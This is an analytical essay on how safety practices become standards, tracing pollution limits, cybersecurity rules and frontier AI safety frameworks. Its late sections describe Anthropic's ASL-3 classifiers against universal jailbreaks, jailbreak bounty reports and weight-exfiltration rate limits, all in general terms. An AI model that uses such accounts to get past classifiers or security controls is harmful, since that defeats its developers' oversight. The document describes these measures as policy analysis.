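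The rules also differ in how much one plant's progress changes the limit for other plants. If the cleanest plant cut its emissions from 10 to 4, the single-best limit would fall by 6, the best-12-percent limit by 1, and the overall average by 0.12. Congress reduced this effect for existing plants by excluding from their average any plant that had only recently reached the lowest achievable rate.

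A best-five rule, which sets the limit at the average of the five best performers, can be weak in a small industry. If one of twelve plants emits 10, another emits 12 and the rest emit 60, the best five include three that emit 60, so the limit would be 40.4. Frontier AI has about twelve companies, so the first one or two to adopt a strong practice would have little effect on a standard set this way.

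Real limits are looser than these averages because the EPA allows for normal day-to-day variation in a plant's emissions. Regulators also have to decide whether to base limits on the best plant overall or on the best performance for each pollutant. Companies have objected that the second approach can produce a combination of limits that no operating plant meets. In 2016 a federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the EPA's practice of setting minimums pollutant by pollutant.

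AI companies could raise the same objection. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company adopting every leading practice found among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. The existence of each practice somewhere does not show that one company could carry out all of them. A rule set at the median would require a score of about 18 percent. Looser wording, such as "state of the art" in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, leaves much of the choice of standard to whoever interprets it.

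### Permits and product targets

Some permit rules base the requirement on the single best performer. In parts of the United States where the air fails national quality standards, a company that wants to build or substantially expand a large plant must meet the lowest achievable emission rate, which is at least as strict as the lowest rate that any plant of the same kind has "achieved in practice". In the example above, the applicant would have to meet a rate of 10, even if only one plant had ever done so.

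This makes a single demonstration very powerful, but only for new construction. The 44 plants that emit 60 units can keep doing so unless another rule covers them, which gives their owners a reason to keep old equipment running. A strict reference rule that covers only new plants can therefore achieve less than a moderate rule that covers all of them.

Japan's Top Runner programme applies a similar idea to products such as air conditioners, refrigerators and cars. The government introduced it through a 1998 amendment to its energy conservation law. Officials identify the most energy-efficient product on the market, consider how much further the technology is likely to improve, and set a target for several years ahead. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across the products it ships, so it can sell an inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones. If the target were 10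 units of energy, a company could sell three appliances that use 8 for every one that uses 16.

According to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, air conditioners became 67.8 percent more efficient between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the 66.1 percent it had expected. Refrigerators improved by 55.2 percent between 1998 and 2004, against an expected 30.5 percent, and television sets by 25.7 percent between 1997 and 2003, against an expected 16.4 percent.

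It is hard to tell how much of this the programme caused. Efficiency would have improved somewhat anyway, and the refrigerator makers beat their target by so much that it may have been too easy. The refrigerator figures also depended on a laboratory test that understated how much electricity the appliances used in homes, and Japan revised the test in 2006.

### Requiring what nobody has done

Reference rules require no more than what somebody has already achieved, apart from adjustments like Top Runner's allowance for future progress. A technology-forcing rule requires performance that no firm has reached and gives the industry a deadline for reaching it.

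Congress did this with car exhaust in 1970, when it required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Carmakers said they could not do it in time. But in 1972, Honda showed in EPA tests that a new engine could meet the 1975 limits. The head of General Motors dismissed the design as unsuitable for his company's larger engines, so Honda modified the engine of a Chevrolet Impala, and that car met the limits too. As with CFC substitutes, the threat of a rule helped produce evidence that the industry could comply.

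The EPA still delayed the deadlines by a year in 1973, after an appeals court told it to reconsider its refusal to do so, but it set interim limits strict enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Congress later postponed the full hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from about 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. Most of the cuts Congress had required were achieved, but five or six years late. A rule based on the best car sold in 1970 would probably not have achieved as much.

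*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines a reference rule with goals that nobody can yet meet. It sets out four levels of assurance that outside auditors could provide about an AI developer's safety and security. It recommends the first level, which it describes as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. It recommends that the companies closest to the state of the art aim soon for the second level, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

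At the fourth level, auditors could rule out that a company had deceived them about anything significant. Brundage and colleagues say the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet, and propose funding research and running pilot audits to make them feasible. Congress took a bigger risk with car exhaust by setting a deadline before carmakers had a way to meet it.

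## What happened when cybersecurity practices became requirements?

Several cybersecurity practices that began with one state or company are now required of many others. Companies must tell people about stolen data, many financial firms must ask for more than a password at login, and software makers expect a deadline when researchers report a flaw. These practices mostly became stricter as they spread. Regular password changes spread just as widely, although they did little good, and some rules still call for them.

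### Telling people about stolen data

In 2002 California became the first US state to require organisations to tell people when an outsider had obtained their personal data. Chance played a large part in the law's passage. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the bill, later listed a spelling error, a newspaper story and the quirks of a departing senator among the reasons it became law (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*). The law took effect in 2003, and at the end of 2004 California was still the only state with such a law.

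In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal information to businesses, announced that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained records on about 145,000 people. At first it notified only the 35,000 in California, where state law required notice, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005). It agreed to notify the others after attorneys general from 19 states pressed it to. Claims Journal (2007) reported that the company used California's law as a guide for the nationwide notices.

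Legislators in other states could now see that the duty was practical and that their own residents lacked its protection. Within days, a bill based on California's law appeared in the Georgia legislature. In Alaska, Gara and Coghill described their bill, *HB 226*, as "modeled after the California law" and pointed out that the breach had affected 251 Alaskans. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 22 states that enacted laws that year. Many of those laws took effect later, so the dates that Romanosky and colleagues collected show the peak in 2006.

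| Year | State laws taking effect | Total in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 | 1 |
| 2005 | 8 | 9 |
| 2006 | 19 | 28 |
| 2007 | 8 | 36 |
| 2008 | 6 | 42 |
| 2009 | 3 | 45 |

Alabama and South Dakota became the last states to pass data breach notification laws in 2018. These laws apply based on where the affected person lives, regardless of where the company is, so a national retailer already needed a way to notify Californians. Extending it to Ohioans probably cost little.

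The laws' effect is hard to measure because once companies have to disclose breaches, the number reported rises even if the true number falls. Romanosky and colleagues instead used identity theft complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They compared changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not, using half-yearly figures from 2002 to 2009. In the published paper, they estimated a reduction of 6.1 percent. In an earlier version, they estimated 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8.

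They describe this as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the complaints covered all identity theft. If breaches cause 35 percent of cases, the top of the range they cite, and the laws affect only those cases, a 6 percent fall in the total would mean that breach-related theft fell by about 17 percent. That seems like a lot for laws that work partly by having companies send letters, since fewer than 10 percent of the people ChoicePoint notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring.

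The laws may have worked more by changing how companies behaved than by changing how consumers did. *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (Schneier, 2007) summarises interviews with seven security officers, who said the duty to notify had empowered them to add access controls, auditing and encryption. Some sent their staff news of other firms' breaches, along with lessons from them. Seven interviews are too few to show how common this was, and security officers have a reason to welcome laws that strengthen their position.

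Later research is less encouraging about the basic duty to notify consumers. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) covered all 50 states using synthetic control, a method that compares each state that adopts a provision with a weighted mix of states that have not yet done so and whose earlier identity theft rates followed a similar path. The basic duty cut identity theft reports by only about 3 to 5 percent. Requiring companies to also notify a state regulator cut reports by about 10 percent, as did covering breaches of encrypted data. Requiring notices even when a company had concluded that the risk to consumers was low raised reports by about 5 percent.

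*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no longer-term fall in the misuse of stolen data. The finding on breaches may be distorted by the counting problem that Romanosky and colleagues tried to avoid, but the finding on misuse is harder to dismiss. The basic duty probably had a small effect at best. Notifying a regulator looks more useful, perhaps because regulators, unlike most consumers, can investigate.

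### From reasonable security to named controls

American law has long prohibited unfair or deceptive business practices, and in the early 2000s the FTC began using that prohibition against companies with poor data security. Its first cases were against companies that had promised good security and not provided it. From 2005 it also argued that weak security could be unfair even if the company had promised nothing. The cases depended on whether a company's security was reasonable, and companies had to work out what that meant from the FTC's guidance and its complaints against others.

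The hotel company Wyndham challenged this approach. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and, the FTC alleged, obtained payment card details for more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required. In August 2015 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead. It held that Wyndham could have weighed the likely harm against the cost of better security, and noted that the FTC had already published a guidebook and brought complaints against other companies over similar failings. Those complaints had helped give Wyndham notice, much as custom does in negligence law.

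A vague standard was harder to use in an order. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a reasonable security programme, ruling that the order did not tell the company what to do. The FTC's later orders were more specific.

The FTC's rules for financial companies followed a similar path. The Safeguards Rule, issued in 2002, required firms such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers to have a written security programme suited to their size and the sensitivity of their data, but left most of the details to them. New York's financial regulator went further in March 2017, requiring, among other things, multi-factor authentication for anyone reaching a company's internal network from outside, unless the company's security chief approved an equivalent control in writing.

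Multi-factor authentication checks a person's identity using at least two different kinds of evidence. The evidence can be something they know, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone or token, or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. Someone who steals a password still needs a second kind of evidence to log in.

In October 2017 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners published a model law, which more than twenty states had adopted by the end of 2023. It followed New York's rule in many respects but was weaker on multi-factor authentication, which it listed only as something a company's controls "may include". A practice can therefore become less strictly required as it spreads, even when the later rule openly borrows from the earlier one.

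The FTC followed New York's regulation more closely. The FTC (2023) confirmed that it had based its 2019 proposal to make the Safeguards Rule more specific "primarily on" that regulation. When it made the proposal, the FTC (2019) argued that more detail would give companies more certainty while leaving them room to adapt. JD Supra's *FTC Looks to NY's Cyber Regulation* (2019) reported that two FTC commissioners dissented because nobody yet had data on the New York rule's impact or efficacy. AFSA (2019), a trade association for lenders, also called it premature to base national rules on a two-year-old state rule.

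This was a fair objection. New York had shown that a regulator could impose the requirements without visibly disrupting the state's financial industry. It had not shown that the requirements reduced breaches, or that small firms such as car dealers, which the FTC's rule covers, could afford them.

The FTC adopted the amendments in October 2021. In *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), it answered the cost argument mainly by pointing to existing practice. It argued that most companies could fill gaps in the security programmes they had needed for almost twenty years, and that affordable multi-factor authentication products were already on sale. The FTC also exempted firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from some requirements, including written risk assessments, but not from multi-factor authentication. It later delayed the main deadline by six months, to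 June 2023.

Several companies wanted the rule to approve codes sent by text message. The FTC refused to endorse or prohibit them. It reasoned that explicit approval would become a safe harbour, letting a company use text messages without considering whether they were good enough for the data at stake. Without that approval, expectations could rise as better methods became cheaper.

A study Google published in 2019 supports this caution. Text-message codes blocked all the automated attacks in the study and 96 percent of bulk phishing, in which attackers send the same deceptive message to many people. But they blocked only 76 percent of attacks aimed at particular individuals. Prompts on a person's device blocked 90 percent of these targeted attacks, and physical security keys blocked all of them.

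These figures show how well the technology works when people use it, not what happens when a rule requires it. In December 2021 New York's regulator warned that weaknesses in multi-factor authentication were the gap attackers most often exploited at financial companies, even though its requirement had been in force for more than three years. Some firms had left older systems uncovered or had not finished setting it up. In 2023 New York broadened the requirement to cover almost anyone using a company's systems, with a final deadline of November 2025.

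The rules may also affect companies they don't cover. The law firm Debevoise, in *The FTC's Strengthened Safeguards Rule* (2021), advised such companies to use the FTC's rule as a guide, since meeting it could help them argue that their security was reasonable. If many lawyers give that advice, a rule for lenders could become an informal test for retailers without any legislature deciding that it should.

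### Deadlines for fixing software flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software can tell the maker privately and wait, or publish at once. Waiting lets the maker delay a fix, while publishing at once reveals the flaw to attackers before users have protection. A fixed deadline is a compromise in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, then publishes it on a set date whether or not the maker has released a fix.

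In 2000, the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles vulnerability reports, adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after they were reported. In 2014, Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, and the team gave every software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Before that, Google's own researchers had for over a decade mostly let software makers decide when flaws were made public. Many fixes took more than six months under that approach, and some flaws were never fixed, according to the team's own account (Google Project Zero, 2019).

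By July 2025, Google's Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without an available patch. In February 2015, it began allowing 14 extra days for fixes that were nearly ready. Of the 1,927 flaws recorded since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (85 percent) within 90 days and another 238 (12 percent) in the grace period. They missed both dates for the other 60 (3 percent).

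The average time makers took to fix a flaw also fell, from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, according to CPS-VO, a research website. Schneier's *Vendors are Fixing Security Flaws Faster* quotes Project Zero, which compared the 52 days with about 80 three years earlier. Project Zero suspected that disclosure policies had become "the de-facto standard in the industry", leaving makers better prepared (PortSwigger, 2022).

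The fall from 80 to 52 days is not good evidence of the deadline's effect, because the deadline had existed since 2014 and automatic updates and better testing could also have shortened the times. The figures also cover only flaws that Project Zero reported, and it acknowledges that some makers gave its reports priority over reports without a deadline. The comparison with the decade before the deadline is stronger evidence. Google was then reporting flaws without a deadline and often waited more than six months for fixes.

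Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline but repeatedly changed the rules around it. From 2020, it waited the full 90 days to publish a flaw's details, even if the fix came on day 20 (Willis, 2020). A year later, it began publishing 30 days after any fix that met the deadline, so that users had time to install it. In a trial announced in 2025, it began naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw (Willis, 2025). Some of these changes gave makers or users more time, while others put more pressure on makers.

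By 2026 AI had weakened the case for the 90-day disclosure deadline. In May, The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reported security researcher Himanshu Anand's argument that this disclosure model rests on outdated assumptions. One is that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it. If several people with similar AI tools can find the same flaw in the same week, 90 days of secrecy mostly protects attackers. Anand also warned that AI can turn a patch into a working attack in half an hour, which makes Project Zero's extra 30 days for installing patches look risky.

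That month, details of two serious Linux flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, were public before most users could get patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had given selected organisations early access to a model unusually good at exploiting flaws. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, warned software makers to expect waves of patches at times they could not control, and noted that smaller companies and open-source maintainers lacked this early access.

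Faster attackers are a reason to shorten the deadline, but a volunteer who receives hundreds of valid reports may need longer to fix each one. Makers met Project Zero's deadline for 97 percent of flaws, but that was when skilled people found flaws slowly, so it is weak evidence that makers could do the same with far more reports.

Lawmakers have made part of the practice a legal duty. From 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are already exploiting, starting with a warning within 24 hours. The act does not adopt Project Zero's deadline for telling the public.

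### Changing passwords every 90 days

Rules that make people change their passwords regularly are older than the web. A 1985 US Department of Defense guideline gave the reasoning as a formula:

P = (L × R) ÷ S

P is the chance that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime, L is how long the password lasts, R is the number of guesses the attacker can make per day, and S is the number of possible passwords. Halving a password's lifetime halves the chance that an attacker guesses it.

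But a user who changes passwords more often has more of them, and the attacker needs to guess only one. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it. If the user picks a new random password every quarter, the attacker has a 25 percent chance each quarter and a 68 percent chance over the year (1 − 0.75⁴). Changing it every day would lower that only to 63 percent. If the attacker can try only 1 percent of possible passwords in a year, the chance is about 1 percent with or without quarterly changes.

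Regular changes can still lock out someone who has stolen a password, unless that person can guess the next one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in 2010 with old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their passwords every three months. Many people had made small, predictable edits, such as increasing a number by one. For 17 percent of accounts, the researchers could use an earlier password to guess the next in fewer than five tries.

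The best-known source of modern password rules is guidance that Bill Burr wrote in 2003 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets many technical standards. It encouraged passwords that mix letters, numbers and symbols, and many people took it as support for changing passwords regularly. Burr had wanted to base the advice on real passwords, but NIST's computer administrators would not share theirs, so he relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s. In 2017 he told The Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret."

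The complexity rules had a similar weakness to the expiry rules. They depended on people choosing characters unpredictably, but many put a capital letter at the start and a "1" or an exclamation mark at the end. In 2010 Weir and colleagues tested NIST's method of estimating password strength against large sets of leaked passwords, including about 32 million from the gaming company RockYou, and found that it did not reliably measure resistance to guessing.

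By then the rules were in many audits and contracts. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose on merchants by contract, had required merchants since 2004 to change passwords at least every 90 days and to use both letters and numbers. In December 2015, Wyndham settled an FTC case about reasonable security and agreed to annual assessments against that standard, which still contained a password rule that researchers had discredited five years earlier.

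Official advice then changed. British government guidance already advised against regular password changes when the FTC's chief technologist, Lorrie Cranor, publicly questioned them in March 2016. NIST reversed its position in June 2017, when its new guideline, SP 800-63B, advised organisations not to impose complexity rules or routine password changes, but to require a new password when there was evidence that someone had compromised the old one. Microsoft removed password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. In 2025 NIST changed "should not" to "shall not" for both kinds of rule, making the advice a requirement.

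The card standard changed much more slowly. Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, still requires password changes every 90 days where a password is the only authentication factor, unless the company continuously analyses the security of its accounts. It also requires passwords to contain both letters and numbers. So a merchant can follow current federal advice on passwords and fail a card industry assessment.

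### Why the password rules lasted

Project Zero and the card industry both chose 90 days, so a fixed number does not explain why Project Zero's practice adapted and the card industry's barely did. An important difference is that Project Zero could measure its results. It knew when each flaw was reported and fixed, and could count how many makers missed the deadline. An organisation that made its staff change their passwords could count the changes, but could not easily tell whether they had stopped any attacks. Researchers had little data on real passwords until attackers began leaking them in bulk.

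The two practices also burdened different people. Software makers that disliked Project Zero's deadline could complain to Google, and the 14-day grace period came partly from such complaints. Password changes took a few minutes from each of millions of employees and customers, who had no say in the policy. A security manager who dropped the practice risked failing an audit or being blamed for the next breach, but was unlikely to be fired for keeping it.

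Each copy of the rule also needed its own correction. NIST could revise its guideline, but not the contracts, audit checklists and company policies that repeated the old advice. Each state likewise had to amend its own breach notification law, but legislatures often added new provisions, and the differences between states let Kesari estimate which ones worked. Kesari therefore argues that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. A uniform national law in 2005 might have spared companies some paperwork, but it would also have removed the differences between states that later showed the value of notifying regulators.

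### Did breaches and lawsuits drive adoption?

A simpler explanation for much of this history is that organisations improved their security because of breaches and lawsuits, and would have done so without an early adopter to copy. The timing gives this some support. No other state copied California's breach notification law during its first year and a half in force, then 22 states passed their own in the year of the ChoicePoint scandal. The FTC's action against Wyndham followed three break-ins, and the insurance commissioners adopted their model law a month after Equifax disclosed a breach affecting about 147 million people.

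ChoicePoint's breach became a scandal largely because California's law had forced the company to reveal it. "They wouldn't necessarily have been telling anybody," the head of the state's privacy office said at the time. Without California's early law, there might have been no public incident for other states to respond to. If harm alone had driven those states' laws, states with more identity theft should have acted sooner, but Romanosky and colleagues checked this in several ways and found no such pattern. Their result does not rule out that the scandal determined when states acted, because a national scandal would affect every state at once. Legislators still took much of the content of their laws from California.

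The security rules for financial companies fit a mixed explanation too. New York proposed its regulation in 2016, a year before the Equifax breach, and the insurance commissioners had also started drafting their model law well before it. The breach probably made the model law easier to pass, but it doesn't explain the text they had already written. The FTC had years of its own cases to draw on, but it still turned to New York's regulation when it wanted specific requirements.

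ChoicePoint shows how legal pressure can create an early adopter. After it settled with 44 states in 2007, a spokesman said the company expected its new practices to be "where the entire industry finds itself", according to InternetNews' *ChoicePoint Settles With 44 States in Data Losses*. Like DuPont after its phase-out decision, ChoicePoint now had a reason to want competitors to follow.

Project Zero's 90-day deadline fits the lawsuit explanation least well. It had no legal force, and most of the flaws it covered had not caused a known breach. Software makers sped up partly because somebody had shown that the deadline was feasible, and partly because they knew Google would publish the flaw on the due date. Official advice and an auditor's checklist were enough to spread password expiry, even though there was no good evidence that it worked and no famous breach or court case in which its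 absence was the deciding factor.

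## How did frontier safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve?

Frontier safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve between September 2023 and March 2025, before any law required one. By comparison, no other state copied California's breach notification law for about the same length of time after it took effect. Most of the twelve companies published their frameworks after governments had set a deadline, and their commitments vary widely.

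### The if-then structure

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer state in advance which capabilities its current protections could not handle, how it would test for them, and what it would do if a model reached them before better protections were ready. It also said that the developer should be prepared to pause in that case, and that outsiders should be able to check whether it had followed its policy.

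The core of such a policy is an if-then commitment, which requires stated safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. In METR's example, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. Its developer would need reliable ways to stop users from getting that help, and enough security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. If the developer couldn't reliably stop users from getting the help, it could not release the model, even to its own staff. If it lacked the required security, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing more models with that ability.

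METR hoped this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found something dangerous. The approach depends on those tests, and METR warned that the science behind them was very new. It also suggested an escape clause for a developer that thought its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. Such a developer might continue in some cases, but it would have to tell its employees, board and government that its own work was no longer safe.

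The first three companies to publish frameworks each built on this structure differently. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

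Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* focused on when to test. The company planned to test its models after each sixfold increase in their effective compute, which combines computing power, data and better algorithms, and after every three months of further training on a finished model. A model could become dangerous between tests, so the company planned to set its warning threshold low enough for a model to reach it at least one full testing interval before becoming dangerous.

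### Eighteen months

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's proposal appeared, but thanked METR for originating the approach. Anthropic hoped that other leading developers would adopt similar policies and start a race to the top. METR predicted that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months.

The British government took up the idea almost at once. Before hosting a summit on AI safety, it asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies. To help readers judge those policies, its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described nine practices, starting with "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for if-then policies. Many leading companies had committed to six of the nine in July 2023, but not to responsible capability scaling. The government stressed that it was not requiring any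 of the practices. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

OpenAI followed in December 2023. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at the summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, copy in the AGORA database). The signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Each company had to publish a framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

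Meta published its framework about a week before that summit, about 17 months after Anthropic did. In March, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such frameworks.

| Date | What happened | Companies with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes; 16 companies sign at Seoul | 3 |
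| July 2024 | Magic publishes | 4 |
| March 2025 | METR counts again after the French summit | 12 |
| December 2025 | METR updates its count | 12 |

Four more companies signed the commitments after the Seoul summit, bringing the total to 20. METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes frameworks from twelve of the 20. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing. Of the 13 original signatories that had no framework when they signed, seven kept the promise. None of the twelve companies with a framework was Chinese, and Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

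### Imitation, government pressure or shared advisers?

The timing favours government pressure as the explanation. Three companies published frameworks in the eight months up to the Seoul summit, nine in the ten months after it, and none between March and December 2025. If a working example had been enough, Meta probably would not have needed 17 months and a summit date to publish. Even Google DeepMind may have timed its framework to the Seoul summit, since it was due to discuss it there the following week, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. The lack of new frameworks after March 2025 is weaker evidence, because all the willing companies may have published by then.

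But the governments based their requests on existing work. The British document described practices that some developers already followed or that researchers had proposed, and the Seoul text has the same sequence of thresholds, safeguards and a halt if the safeguards fall short. Officials could ask 16 companies to sign because three had already published something similar. Without those examples, the companies could more easily have objected that nobody knew how to write such a document.

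The early frameworks also contain direct evidence of copying. OpenAI credited other organisations with publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and encouraged the rest of the industry to do the same, but it linked to METR's proposal rather than Anthropic's policy. OpenAI also presented its framework as a way of meeting its July 2023 commitments. A footnote in Google DeepMind's framework cites the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI together. The company had therefore read all four, but the footnote does not show which one persuaded it.

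Shared advisers account for some of the resemblance. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both thanked METR for its expertise, and METR has since written sample frameworks and offered to help companies with their own. SaferAI, the nonprofit that compares frameworks, helped the Emirati company G42 write one. Employees who changed jobs may also have brought ideas with them, but a published framework would not normally record that.

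The most plausible account combines these explanations. METR developed the format, Anthropic showed that a leading developer would adopt it, and most of the others published because governments had set a deadline. Competition therefore explains less than the race-to-the-top account claims. It may have influenced OpenAI, which published three months after a close rival, but it did not lead most of the twelve to publish within a year. The public commitment at Seoul had more effect, although nearly half the companies that had promised a framework did not produce one.

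### Putting stricter safeguards into practice

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it had promised for ASL-3. This was the clearest evidence that a company could carry out a demanding part of its framework.

A model reaches the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic must also apply the stricter safeguards if it has not established that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. The company had not determined whether the model reached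 the threshold, but it could not rule it out.

The main safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content as it appears. To build them, Anthropic wrote a description of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, had a model generate thousands of artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

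Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Building a weapon takes many difficult steps over a long time, so an attacker would need help repeatedly. A jailbreak that extracts one fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, matters much less. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, ran slower checks on past conversations, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of finding a weakness.

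The second group of safeguards protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, many of them already common at other security-conscious companies. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. A more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and only one megabyte could leave each second, copying them out would take more than eleven days, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic described these rate limits as preliminary. The standard also does not cover the most capable attackers, including state hackers who single out the company.

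Anthropic has published some information about cost. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks in May 2025, at the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need. Anthropic described the extra computing cost of the classifiers as "moderate". In research on the first generation, it was 23.7 percent, with a 0.38 percent rise in refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic later reported a new design that added only about 1 percent. For a company that spends $100 million a year running its models, the extra cost would fall from $23.7 million to about $1 million. Anthropic published both methods, so a company that adopts classifiers now can start with the cheaper one.

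After this, a rival that sells access to a model on its own servers can hardly argue that such safeguards would ruin it. The evidence is less useful for judging companies that let anyone download their weights. Anthropic notes in its standard that such companies may find its tests impossible to pass, because users can remove safeguards by training the model further. The cost figures also come only from Anthropic and do not give a total. They also do not show that the safeguards are adequate. Testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it could fix, and nobody knows how many determined attackers the remaining defences would stop.

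It is hard to tell how many companies followed. Anthropic (2026) reported that some had introduced similar classifiers against biological misuse, but did not name them. Several companies had at least promised safeguards at a similar level of model capability. According to METR's December 2025 update, OpenAI's framework required safeguards before the release of any model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and G42 and Microsoft had set thresholds for models that could help people with limited training.

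These thresholds look alike, but their effects can differ depending on the baseline they use. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed. If a company instead compared its model with whatever its rivals already offered, each new release would make the next one look less dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors and warns that this could lower standards across the industry.

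### Anthropic's account of its own policy

When Anthropic released the third version of its policy in February 2026, it also published an assessment of the first two. It judged that the policy had worked well inside the company, because staff had to build better classifiers before they could launch new models, and that the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible at "reasonable costs". It also credited the policy with informing later laws and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months.

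Other hopes had failed, including Anthropic's expectation that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before the work had finished.

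This is a serious problem for a standard based on thresholds. If the evidence is unclear, a cautious company will add safeguards early and pay for them, while a less cautious one can conclude from similar results that its model needs none. Outsiders would struggle to show that the second company had broken its promise. METR's 2023 warning that testing was immature turned out to be well founded.

Anthropic also concluded that it might not be able to meet its higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security able to withstand the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.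 In return, Anthropic promised detailed risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic has a stake in this account, in which it takes credit for its rivals' policies. It was also loosening some of its own commitments at the time, which gave it a reason to stress obstacles outside its control. Its claim that ASL-3 costs were reasonable helps its case for asking others to meet the same standard. Its admission about thresholds is more credible because it reflects badly on a system Anthropic designed and promoted.

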